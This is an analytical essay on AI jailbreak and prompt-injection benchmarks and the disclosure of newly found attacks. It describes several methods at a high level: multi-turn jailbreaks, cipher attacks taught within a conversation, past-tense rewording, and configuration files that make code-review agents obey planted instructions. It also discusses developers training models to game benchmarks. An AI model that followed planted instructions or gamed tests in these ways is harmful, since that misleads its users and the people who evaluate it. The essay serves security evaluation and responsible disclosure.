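The best-known benchmarks, including HarmBench and MLCommons's AILuminate, test one message at a time. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares 30,090 single messages with 6,986 attacks within longer conversations, across 15 commercial models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that companies need more testing.

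| Model | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A buyer would choose Gemini 3 Pro over Nova 2 Lite based on the single-message results alone, but would choose Nova 2 Lite based on the results for conversations.

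The Nova result also shows that the comparison reflects more than conversation length. An attacker who can send several messages could always begin with one that works by itself, so extra messages shouldn't reduce overall success. The lower rate must have another cause, such as different requests or the way Cisco counts successes. Cisco doesn't say that the two tests used the same requests, and it reports the share of attacks that succeeded rather than the share of conversations in which at least one did. These factors could explain part of the increases for the other models.

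The figures are enough reason to run both kinds of test, because a low score on one can go with a high score on the other. They don't measure how much danger each extra message adds.

### When a buyer reads "passed"

Suppose a supplier offers the shop a new assistant and advertises that its model passed FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI sent direct requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the shop's owner still wouldn't know whether the assistant would follow instructions planted in product reviews.

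A test result may not apply to the version of a model that a customer buys. In Cisco's test, turning reasoning off roughly doubled the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, and a customer may not know which setting her supplier uses. Developers can also train a model against a published test without making it more robust in general.

False assurance could do more damage when it comes from a regulator, because many buyers would then rely on the same result. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems. Companies might then do only enough to pass. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They warn of a "false sense of security", and *PIArena* (2026) uses the same words about defences tested only on fixed templates.

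A test of known techniques is a minimum standard. FAR.AI calls its test the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, and Timm and colleagues write that meeting it does not guarantee a secure model. They consider failing it much more informative, because failure means attackers can get through with methods that other companies already block. A regulator could therefore use the standard to reject a product, but would need other evidence before approving one, because no number of failed attacks proves that a model has no weaknesses.

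This is a good reply as long as people report the result as a minimum, which FAR.AI does not do consistently. Its report labels safeguards "Strong" in any domain where the estimated cost of a first jailbreak is above $5,000. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol get the label in every domain, although nobody tried adaptive attacks on them in this study. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get it for biology, where the judge missed a third of successful attacks. FAR.AI also calls the problem fixable because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, but it had looked almost entirely for known classes.

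*RAISED* (2026), a paper about a defence against prompt injection, is a better example of how to report a limited test. The researchers tested their defence with static attacks and then tried an adaptive attacking program. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never had a successful attack to learn from. The researchers wrote that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to static attacks.

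A supplier could do the same in a few sentences: "In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for this model among 1,500 combinations of 67 mostly public, static techniques. The requests concerned weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI did not test adaptive attacks or attacks on AI agents." The shop's owner could then see that she still needs to test the product reviews.

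## Keeping a benchmark's attacks secret

Suppose the shop's developer publishes her harmless prompt-injection test, the planted review that asks the assistant to end its answer with the word "pineapple". A supplier who wants a good score could train its model to ignore any review that mentions pineapples. The model would pass the test but still obey a review that sends customers to a fake payment page. Improving on published test items without becoming more robust to other attacks is called benchmark overfitting.

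She can prevent this by keeping the review secret, even though nobody could use the review to do harm. Benchmark makers therefore have two reasons to hide their attacks: to stop attackers from using them and to stop developers from training on them. They often give both reasons together, but the two can lead to different decisions.

### Misuse and overfitting

| Test item | Use to an attacker | Use as a secret test | What to do with it |
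|---|---|---|---|
| A planted review asking for the word "pineapple" | None | High | Hide it, or change the word for each test |
| A jailbreak that works only on an old open-weight model | Considerable, while people still run the old copies | Almost none for new models | Withhold it, though the benchmark no longer needs it |
| A jailbreak that works on current models | High | High | Hide it for both reasons |
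| A forum prompt that every model blocks | Almost none | Almost none | Publish it |

The two reasons also require keeping an attack secret from different people. A benchmark maker worried about misuse should tell the model's developer about the attack immediately, because the developer may be able to fix the weakness, but a maker worried about overfitting has to hide it from the developer. Once the weakness is fixed, secrecy may no longer be needed to prevent misuse, but preventing overfitting requires secrecy for as long as the attack stays in the test.

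Developers can overfit to a benchmark unintentionally. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit consortium that makes industry benchmarks, notes that many developers forbid training on test data but struggle to keep it out of their enormous training sets. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, says that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. The models may also have improved, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

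MLCommons supports its case for secrecy with BenchRisk, a framework that checks benchmarks for 57 ways they can fail. Across 26 benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, while MLCommons's own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but several of its authors, including Sean McGregor and Alicia Parrish, also worked on the MLCommons benchmarks. The scores rate benchmark quality, so they don't measure how many developers have trained on a test.

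### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons has built a jailbreak benchmark from widely known techniques and kept the attacks secret. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) introduced version 0.5. The researchers sent 1,200 harmful requests to 39 unnamed open-weight models, first in plain form and then with the jailbreaks. Safe replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and 35 of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack.

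They found that a few attacks did much of the damage and the weakest had almost no effect, so the result depended heavily on which attacks they had chosen. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a more systematic way to choose. That version, 0.7, presents a taxonomy of attacks and no new scores. It sorts single-message jailbreaks by how they manipulate a model, regardless of the harmful request, and places each attack in exactly one class. The researchers argue that without such a scheme, famous role-play prompts crowd out less familiar attacks, and a model may look safer only because the mix of attacks has changed.

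They also divide the techniques into tiers. Tier 1 is a representative group that the benchmark reports on. They chose it using evidence from researchers and practitioners, and considered how well the team can implement each attack. Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives the first full results. By then the taxonomy had four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and the team had implemented 12 attacks, with at least one in each category. They later dropped one because their automated judge couldn't handle it. It was the only attack in its category, so the results cover 11 attacks in seven categories.

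MLCommons takes all the attacks from research papers, practitioner reports or community submissions, and invents none itself. This is close to a rule of including only publicly documented techniques, but it doesn't require an attack to be public already. In February, MLCommons invited people to submit "novel, well-documented" jailbreaks. A novel submission could enter the benchmark before the public has heard of it, and outsiders can't check whether any did, because the names of the attacks are secret.

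The team also tuned each attack by trying its documented settings on about 15 requests and three models and keeping those that succeeded most often. Like Souly and colleagues' ranking of public jailbreaks, the resulting list of best settings is new information even if every technique is public.

The seed requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000. The team chose them in four steps:

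1. They sent the practice requests to 12 models.
2. They kept a request only if at least two models answered it unsafely, as evidence that it could draw out something harmful.
3. They ranked the remaining requests by how many models had answered safely, since a jailbreak test needs safe behaviour to break, and took the top 75 for each type of harm.
4. Two people picked 24 of each 75, preferring short and clear requests that would work with many techniques.

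With 11 types of harm, this gave 264 seed requests.

Secrecy also influenced the choice of models. All eight are open-weight, partly because this let MLCommons control who kept a record of the prompts. Testing a closed model on its developer's servers would have let the developer save every attack prompt. The benchmark therefore has no results yet for the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which many buyers would most like to compare. MLCommons plans to add closed models later and is arranging agreements with providers to allow its tests. Those agreements can stop a provider from blocking the prompts as abuse, but the provider will still receive them.

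### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons measures how much safety a model loses under attack:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

In an example from MLCommons, a model that gives 80% safe replies normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. Across the eight models in version 1.0, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap was

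(100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points

This average combines two very different groups. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about −0.5, or almost no gap. The average therefore depends on how many models of each size were tested. The team had planned to test ten, but two became unavailable when the hosting company changed its catalogue. If both had been small models with typical gaps, the average would have been about 10 points.

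The average gap also depends on how models are grouped by size. MLCommons counts models with up to 31 billion parameters as small, but it puts Google's Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, among the large ones. If it had counted as small, the average gap for small models would have fallen below 16 points.

The published figures show that the results for particular harms rest on small samples. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests per type of harm, giving 192 replies. Unsafe replies about violent crime rose the most, from 1.56% (three replies) to 16.67%. Help with weapons of mass harm rose from 3.65% (seven replies) to 17.85%. Unsafe replies about sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

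Role-play and template attacks had the highest average success rate, 35.7%, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encoding, direct attempts to override the rules, and small changes to the wording had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. But encoding did best in the shop's invented test, so a maker who tested only the shop's assistant could easily misjudge which techniques matter in general.

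Maple and colleagues point out that the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since version 0.5. The fall in the gap from 19.81 points in that version to 7.57 therefore doesn't mean that models became safer.

### Models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe replies less often to jailbreak attacks than to plain requests. Several things can produce this seemingly strange result.

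The model may not understand the disguised request. If the shop's assistant can't read Morse code, it will reply with something useless and harmless, and the judge will record the reply as safe. Or the assistant may answer in Morse code, and the judge may miss a leaked discount code because it can't decode the answer.

Third, the developer may have trained the model to recognise the disguise. The model might then refuse every message in Morse code, including a customer's question about opening hours. That blocks attacks, but it also blocks some harmless customers and may not help against a disguise the developer hasn't seen. Or the model may recognise the harmful request inside the disguise, which is the robustness a buyer would want.

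Maple and colleagues write that their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They may later test whether models refuse because of the disguise or because of the request inside it. Testing harmless versions of the requests in the same templates, as in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, would help, because a model that refuses those too is probably reacting to the disguise.

Chance may also explain some of the small gaps. One model's plain-request score comes from 264 replies. If 11% of them are unsafe, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points, assuming the requests were a random sample, which they weren't. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 3.3 points, so it may not have become less safe under attack.

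### What MLCommons publishes

| Material | Public | Withheld | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The taxonomy, and success rates by category averaged over all models | Names of the attacks, finished prompts, templates, settings and code | Misuse and overfitting |
| Seed requests | How the team chose them, and the practice set they came from | Which attack went with which request | Overfitting |
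| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and the cut-off scores | Overfitting |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and gap, and results by harm averaged over all models | Each model's results by type of harm or category of attack | Accuracy, and misuse for the gravest harms |
| Records | A description of what MLCommons keeps | Prompts, replies, human labels and scores, except to authorised reviewers | Misuse and overfitting |

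The team also withheld some results because of concerns about accuracy, which are separate from the need to hide the attacks. Each model's plain-request result for one type of harm rests on 24 replies, so a single reply changes it by more than 4 percentage points. The judge's mistakes add to the uncertainty, and the team couldn't calculate a margin of error that included them. They therefore decided not to publish these results until they can attach proper margins of error. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect to keep publishing only averages over all models, partly because of the severity of the possible harm.

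Withholding the names of the attacks mainly prevents overfitting, because a developer who knew them could train against exactly those 12. An attacker would learn little from the names, since the techniques are supposed to be known already. Withholding the finished prompts and tuned settings does more to prevent misuse, because attackers could use those directly.

The category results reveal the success rates of some individual attacks, though not their names. With 11 attacks in seven categories, at least three categories must contain only one attack.

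MLCommons has also changed what it tells developers. For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues said they were privately describing the attacks to the models' owners, but they refused to name the source papers because this could compromise the benchmark. An owner given a good enough description could probably have found the paper. By version 1.0, Maple and colleagues recommended telling developers about the general weakness while protecting the test items. This makes the test harder to game, but a developer who knows only the general weakness may take longer to fix it.

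Some of the secrecy is weaker than it appears in the table. A developer doesn't need to know which 264 of the 12,000 practice requests the team used, because it can train on all of them. MLCommons plans to draw future seed requests from a private set, which would prevent this.

### Benchmarks that publish their attacks

JailbreakBench, by contrast, requires people who submit an attack to make its artifacts public, according to Maple and colleagues. An artifact includes the finished prompt and a record of the model's reply. Goel and colleagues note that the collection contains attack strings from three methods, including GCG and PAIR. A sceptic can check a claim that an attack works on an open-weight model by sending the same string to the same model.

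Publishing the attacks suits a benchmark for researchers comparing new attacks and defences, who mainly need to check each other's claims, better than it suits a public ranking of models. A company selling a model has more to gain from a high score, and if the attack strings are public, it can train the model to refuse them. Nasr and colleagues found that some defences with near-perfect benchmark scores were among the easiest to break. This suggests that the risk is serious, though it doesn't prove that anyone trained on the test.

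A benchmark's maker can also release some of its prompts and keep the rest private. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, and MLCommons can use the official set to check whether any improvements carry over to prompts the developers haven't seen. SORRY-Bench, another safety benchmark, controls who can download its dataset and tracks versions.

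Organisers of a public prompt-injection contest could split their entries in a similar way. They might publish the injections that no longer work on any tested model, send the working ones to the affected developers and keep a random sample for later tests. But they would have to withhold that sample from developers, who could train against it. The published entries would help people study how attacks work, but they would probably make a poor test, since old contest attacks almost always failed in Kurakin and colleagues' study.

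### What outsiders can't check

An outsider can't rerun version 1.0, but she could build a similar test from the public taxonomy, the practice requests and the scoring rules, then run it on the same eight models. If her results agreed with MLCommons's, both would become more credible. If they disagreed, she wouldn't know why, because using different attacks can change the results a lot.

Keeping the attacks secret conflicts with MLCommons's goals. In the February paper, Maple and colleagues complained that many benchmarks come with no principled reason for their choice of attacks, so auditors can't verify that the tests are representative. They wanted version 1.0 to be reproducible across organisations. Outsiders can see from the taxonomy which categories the test covers, but they have to trust MLCommons that the attack in each category is a good example of it.

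Secrecy can also protect a bad test from criticism, and bad tests are common. *Position* (2025) argues that LLM safety evaluations lack robustness, and lists small and repetitive datasets, buggy software and a lack of manual checks among their usual problems. Stanford University (2025) reports that Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong examined thousands of benchmarks and found as many as one in 20 invalid. The article mentions tens of thousands of benchmarks spread over several datasets, so "benchmarks" may mean individual questions. At that rate, about 13 of MLCommons's 264 seed requests would be flawed.

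Version 1.0 had at least one mistake that outsiders probably couldn't have found. The team meant to exclude any model used to create the attacks, because attacks tuned on a model may work unusually well against it. After running the test, they discovered that they had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested, to create one attack. They kept the model in and disclosed the error. They calculate that removing the attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate under attack by at most a tenth of its safe rate. An unsafe rate of 30%, for example, would fall to no lower than 23%. They say the correction wouldn't change Qwen's grade.

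The judge's measured error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. When the team compared its verdicts with human labels on 859 replies, the judge had marked 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that rate, it would mark 37.9% of the benchmark's replies as unsafe even if all of them were safe. Yet it marked only 18.65% as unsafe under attack and 11.08% without an attack. Perhaps the 859 replies were unusually hard to judge, while most replies in the benchmark were plain refusals.

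Readers can notice this mismatch because MLCommons published the error rates, but they can't resolve it without seeing the replies. The human labels have weaknesses too. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but only one person labelled each of the remaining 819.

Maple and colleagues work for many organisations, including Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. They don't explain which contributors had access to the secret attacks. Nothing suggests that anyone passed the attacks on, but a list of people with access would help buyers judge whether the attacks were likely to stay secret, and it would reveal nothing about the attacks themselves.

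### Whether secrecy achieves much when the sources are public

Some people may object that MLCommons is hiding information anyone can look up. Fang and colleagues' paper on Jailbreak Foundry cites a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and more than 200 catalogued attacks. An attacker can read these papers, and the Jailbreak Foundry software can turn many of them into working code.

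If the concern is misuse, this is a strong objection to hiding the names of the attacks but a weaker one to hiding the finished prompts and the records, because an attacker could learn from them which known attacks still work on which models.

The objection mostly fails for overfitting. If a developer knows that the benchmark uses 12 attacks from a pool of 200 but doesn't know which, they have to defend against all 200 to be sure of a good score. That is much better than training against only 12, and roughly what a benchmark of known attacks should encourage. A good score still wouldn't show that the model could resist a new attack.

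### Auditors, records and new test items

MLCommons has three main ways of addressing the difficulty of checking a benchmark whose attacks are secret. It offers authorised auditors and trusted researchers controlled access to the attacks. It keeps the prompts, replies, labels and scores so that a reviewer can investigate a disputed result later. It also plans to replace test items as they become less useful, which should make leaks less damaging.

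Controlled access can answer most objections about reproducibility, provided that the reviewers are independent and can publish criticism. An auditor could read the replies to find out whether the three negative gaps came from refusals, nonsense or mistakes by the judge, and report the answer without publishing any attack prompts.

Records help only if they stay unchanged. Goel and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a registry of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. On the day it releases the scores, MLCommons could publish a fingerprint of the complete attack set without revealing the attacks. If it later showed the set to an auditor, she could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had replaced a weak attack in the meantime.

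Replacing test items is more complicated, because a new item may be easier or harder than the old one. If the shop's developer replaces a difficult encoding attack with an easy one, her assistant's score will improve even though the assistant hasn't changed. Exam boards handle this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is separately from how able each candidate is. MLCommons intends to use it to decide when a prompt no longer distinguishes between models and to keep the mix of difficulty steady as it adds and removes prompts. It will also record who wrote each prompt, when and why.

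Outsiders could then inspect some retired items. Once a prompt has left the test, publishing it no longer causes overfitting on that test, so the only reason left to hide it is the risk of misuse. Harmless items could become public immediately. Jailbreaks that still work on downloaded copies of old models might have to stay private indefinitely.

The benchmark has had little outside review so far. Maple and colleagues report only one inspection of the attack implementations, by an MLCommons member organisation. Working group members and outside experts also saw preliminary results and the disclosure plan, and child-safety specialists reviewed the approach to that category. These consultations may have improved the decisions about publication, but Maple and colleagues don't report that anyone consulted reran the benchmark. Independent auditors have had little time to do so because the results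 are new. Until one does, buyers have to rely largely on MLCommons's word for the scores.

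## When a newly found attack may be added

Suppose a tester discovers an encoding, unlike any published, that gets the discount code out of the shop's assistant almost every time, and she offers it to the maintainer of a red-teaming tool. If the maintainer adds it today, attackers and defenders will learn about it at the same time, before the company that trained the model has had time to respond. If he never adds it, the shop can't test for it.

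Security researchers have dealt with this problem in ordinary software for decades, usually through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected developer first and publishing after an agreed time.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Suppose the tester had instead found that the shop's checkout software lets anyone read other customers' orders. She and the software's maker would normally go through five steps:

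1. The tester reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the maker to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and works out which versions of the software have it.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period during which neither discusses the flaw in public.
4. The maker writes a fix, tests it and sends customers an update.
5. Both sides publish. The maker tells customers why they need the update, and the tester explains what she found and gets credit for it.

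The embargo needs an end date. Without one, the maker can keep the flaw secret forever and has little reason to spend money on fixing it. If the maker knows that the tester will publish in June, it has to fix the flaw by then or explain the delay to customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and that the finder could still warn other affected parties privately in the meantime.

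When products from several makers share a flaw, somebody has to coordinate the makers. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. It receives reports, works with the makers on fixes and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out, so no single maker can suppress the finding indefinitely.

A toolmaker can wait until after the fifth step to add a test. By then the test mainly helps customers check whether they have installed the update.

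### Why jailbreaks are harder to coordinate

A jailbreak often works on models from several companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that a responsible researcher might want to report a flaw to a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

Waiting for a dozen companies is also much harder than waiting for one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company independently has an 80% chance of fixing the problem within 90 days and a 2% chance of leaking the attack in that time. The chance that all 12 finish in time is 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. A maintainer who promises to wait for everybody may therefore wait a very long time while the risk of a leak grows.

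*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a paper about prompt injections against AI agents, includes roughly that promise. The researchers will not publicly release their dataset, their attack generator or any details about particular products until they have told every affected vendor and given each a standard period to fix the problem. They posted the preprint before they had told every vendor, so some vendors may have learned about this type of attack from it. But the preprint gives only overall success rates and no working attack on a named product, so it probably helped attackers little.

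It is also less clear when a jailbreak has been fixed. The checkout software either shows other people's orders or it doesn't, whereas a model's developer may only be able to make an attack work less often. If the encoding attack's success rate falls from 28% to 2%, a customer who tries 50 times still has a 64% chance of getting the code. The tester and the developer could reasonably disagree about whether that reduction ends the embargo.

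Blocking the reported message does not always block the attack. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) had an LLM reword two successful prompt injections in ten ways each, and all 20 new versions worked. They tried this on only one model and one workflow, but the result is a good reason to test a fix against reworded attacks.

Some weaknesses also need more than a patch. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture in response to one severe jailbreak. An embargo long enough to change a filter may be far too short for a rebuild like that.

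An embargo is less useful for an open-weight model. Telling the developer first can still improve the next version, and businesses that run the current one can put a filter in front of it. But attackers with their own copies won't install the filter, so an embargo only delays when they learn of the attack.

### Four release decisions from 2026

Researchers who found new attacks in 2026 made quite different decisions about whom to tell and what to publish.

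| Systems attacked | Who heard first | What the researchers published | What they held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that protect commercial chatbots | Two companies, at least six weeks before | The general idea and the results | Code, attack strings and important details of the method |
| AI agents that review software | GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for an agreed period | The testing tool and working attacks | None of the 11 attack scenarios evaluated |
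| Chatbots that can learn a cipher | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, more than three months before | The method and example replies | Code |
| Image generators | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, before submitting the paper | The method and part of the dataset | The rest of the dataset and sensitive images |

The UK's AI Security Institute made the most cautious of these decisions when it published its Boundary Point Jailbreaking paper in February. The paper showed that an automated search could find jailbreaks that got past the filters of two leading AI companies. By the time it came out, both companies had reproduced the attack with the institute's help and were working on defences.

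The institute also checked whether leaving out details would slow anyone down. It watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that they would need substantial further research. This is better evidence than most researchers offer for withholding material. The finding may not hold for long, because AI coding agents keep getting better at filling in missing details.

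Six weeks was probably not enough to solve the problem, but the institute didn't claim it was. It argued that no single patch could remove the weakness, that skilled attackers were probably exploring similar ideas, and that defenders needed to start looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. If so, a longer embargo would mainly have delayed the warning. But because the paper withholds so much, a business can't use it to test its own filter without doing the same research.

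The AI Security Institute also had existing relationships with developers, which most testers lack. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes continuing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. A tester working alone would have had to find the right people to contact first.

Isbarov and colleagues released much more. They studied AI agents that automatically review proposed changes to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change. In the most serious attacks, the change included a configuration file that the agent treated as instructions from the project's owner. Agents from all four AI providers they tested were vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

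The researchers sent GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full instructions for reproducing the attacks, along with possible defences. After the agreed period, they released their tool with working versions of all 11 attack scenarios.

Releasing attacks on AI agents in GitHub workflows is easier to justify than releasing a working jailbreak, because project owners can do much of the repair themselves. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Nobody could warn all their owners privately. A one-line change to the settings stopped three of nine attacks without affecting ordinary reviews. Combining several defences stopped all nine, but the agents completed only three of five ordinary review tasks. Owners who have the attacks can find out which defences their own projects need.

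But the warnings may not have reached everyone. Two of the attacks also worked every time on GitLab and Hugging Face, which host software projects and AI models, but Isbarov and colleagues don't list either among the companies they told. They also sent no separate notice about two attacks because other people had already made attacks of that kind public. Owiredu-Ashley gave a similar reason for telling nobody about the jailbreaks in ADVERSA.

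*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes what can happen to a researcher without such contacts. The paper's attack teaches a model a secret code during the conversation and then uses the code for harmful requests. It succeeded in all five attempts against Gemini 3 Flash and in four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude's answers contained little detail. Against GPT-5.5, it succeeded in one of five attempts on its own and in every attempt when combined with a known jailbreak.

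The three companies responded very differently:

- Rivasseau emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful feedback. After messages to individual researchers, one replied and promised to pass on a detailed report.
- OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its content form on 20 May, asked for no secrecy that Rivasseau mentions, and passed the findings to the teams responsible.
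- Google didn't reply to two reports sent through Gemini's own feedback function on the same day.

A company that doesn't reply to a report may still be working on the problem. By 5 June, Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. Rivasseau had recommended that change because the attack depends on the model answering without reasoning first. Rivasseau would like to believe that the report played a role, but Anthropic may have made the change for other reasons. If Anthropic had confirmed the report and explained its response, toolmakers would know whether to treat the attack as fixed.

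The paper came out in September without the code, which Rivasseau plans to release only once it is useless to attackers. Withholding the code probably protects less than it seems to, because the attack consists of ordinary messages and the paper explains the method. A patient person could try it without writing a program.

*PAST2HARM* (2026) makes the strongest case for publishing quickly. It applies to image generators an adaptive version of a known jailbreak for text models, which rewords requests into the past tense. The researchers tested 100 requests on three models and proposed no defence. They argue that disclosing a well-documented weakness promptly helps the safety community more than publishing a more comprehensive study six months later.

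This is a good argument against withholding a finding while collecting more data, but a weak one against an embargo, because the researchers could have told the companies immediately and continued testing while the companies worked on a fix. They notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper, but they don't mention an agreed publication date. An embargo would also have been less useful for Stability AI's model, SDXL, which has open weights.

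The researchers say they describe the reworded requests only in general terms and will give the full dataset to vetted researchers. But the paper also includes the instruction they used to make another model reword any request, so readers have much less need for the withheld examples.

*REPRO* (2026), an October paper about an automated attack tool, reverses the usual order of notifying vendors before publishing. The researchers release the code and a library of strategies, and promise to send vendors the attacks they found on request. Attackers can therefore run the code before a company has noticed the paper and asked for its results. Sending each tested company its own results before the release would have taken only a few messages. The researchers describe their release policy as an ongoing judgment and invite feedback, so they may still send the results without being asked.

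### The dispute over where to report

Coordinated disclosure depends on companies accepting reports, and many don't. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the published policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 18% (48 companies) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

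Even a company with a reporting channel may refuse jailbreak reports. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking, only three accepted it as a vulnerability, compared with ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection and all of those that mentioned unauthorised access to data. A tester who makes the shop's assistant reveal another customer's address will therefore probably find it easier to report the problem than one who makes it write something forbidden.

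These figures describe policies as of August 2025, and a company may act on reports of vulnerabilities that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. A maintainer should therefore report an attack even if the company's policy doesn't cover it.

Companies give several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google said in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, don't suit problems with a model's behaviour, because nobody can fix those problems directly. Meta excluded problems that testers can't reproduce consistently. Meta's objection is easier to answer if the report gives the number of attempts and successes,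 since an attack that works in 28% of attempts may well fail the first time the company tries it.

Google also argues that users should report jailbreaks through the product because fixing them takes long-term work. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark a reply as unsafe but could not explain the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. On a separate legal form, Google warned that it might take no action.

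Jailbreaks are hard to fix, so Google should get more time, but it should still accept a full report. A developer can't begin long-term work on a method that nobody has described to it. Product feedback may be enough for a user who sees one offensive answer, but a tester with a universal jailbreak needs to send a description of the attack, the models it affects and the success rates.

Google's exclusion also covers only some prompt attacks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Google sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere.

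#### Confidentiality and severity

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, testers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to discuss what they find without permission. Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. OpenAI's covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

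An NDA can usefully stop a tester from publishing a dangerous jailbreak before the company has responded. An embargo does the same for a limited time, whereas an indefinite NDA may prevent the tester from ever offering the attack to a red-teaming tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that testers can't be sure whether they may warn another company whose models have the same weakness.

They propose narrower agreements that keep harmful replies and full prompts confidential but let testers publish a general account after a fix or a set period. Testers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the attack. A general account wouldn't give toolmakers a finished test, but they might be able to write one from it.

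Companies also decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often using criteria they don't publish. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. A developer that advertises its safeguards has an incentive to rate a jailbreak as minor. It may also know something the tester doesn't, such as whether its monitoring would have caught the attacker. Publishing the criteria would help show which of these explains a low rating.

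Anthropic runs a programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and its terms are much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure than those of the weapons bounties. The company set it up after a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected companies. The programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of that model, and Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

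#### One report for many companies

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations, nine allow public disclosure, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. Only Google and CERT/CC ask on their forms whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, which a company needs to know to decide how fast to act.

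The researchers built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, to reduce this work. The reporter fills in six to 30 fields, and the tool produces a standard report that other software can read. The tool also suggests developers, coordinators and databases that may need the report, and the reporter chooses among them. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, which would be an obvious target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws.

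It also accepts safety problems that a security team might reject, following Longpre and others' 2025 argument for a broad definition of AI flaws. People can therefore report a jailbreak even if it doesn't qualify as a conventional vulnerability.

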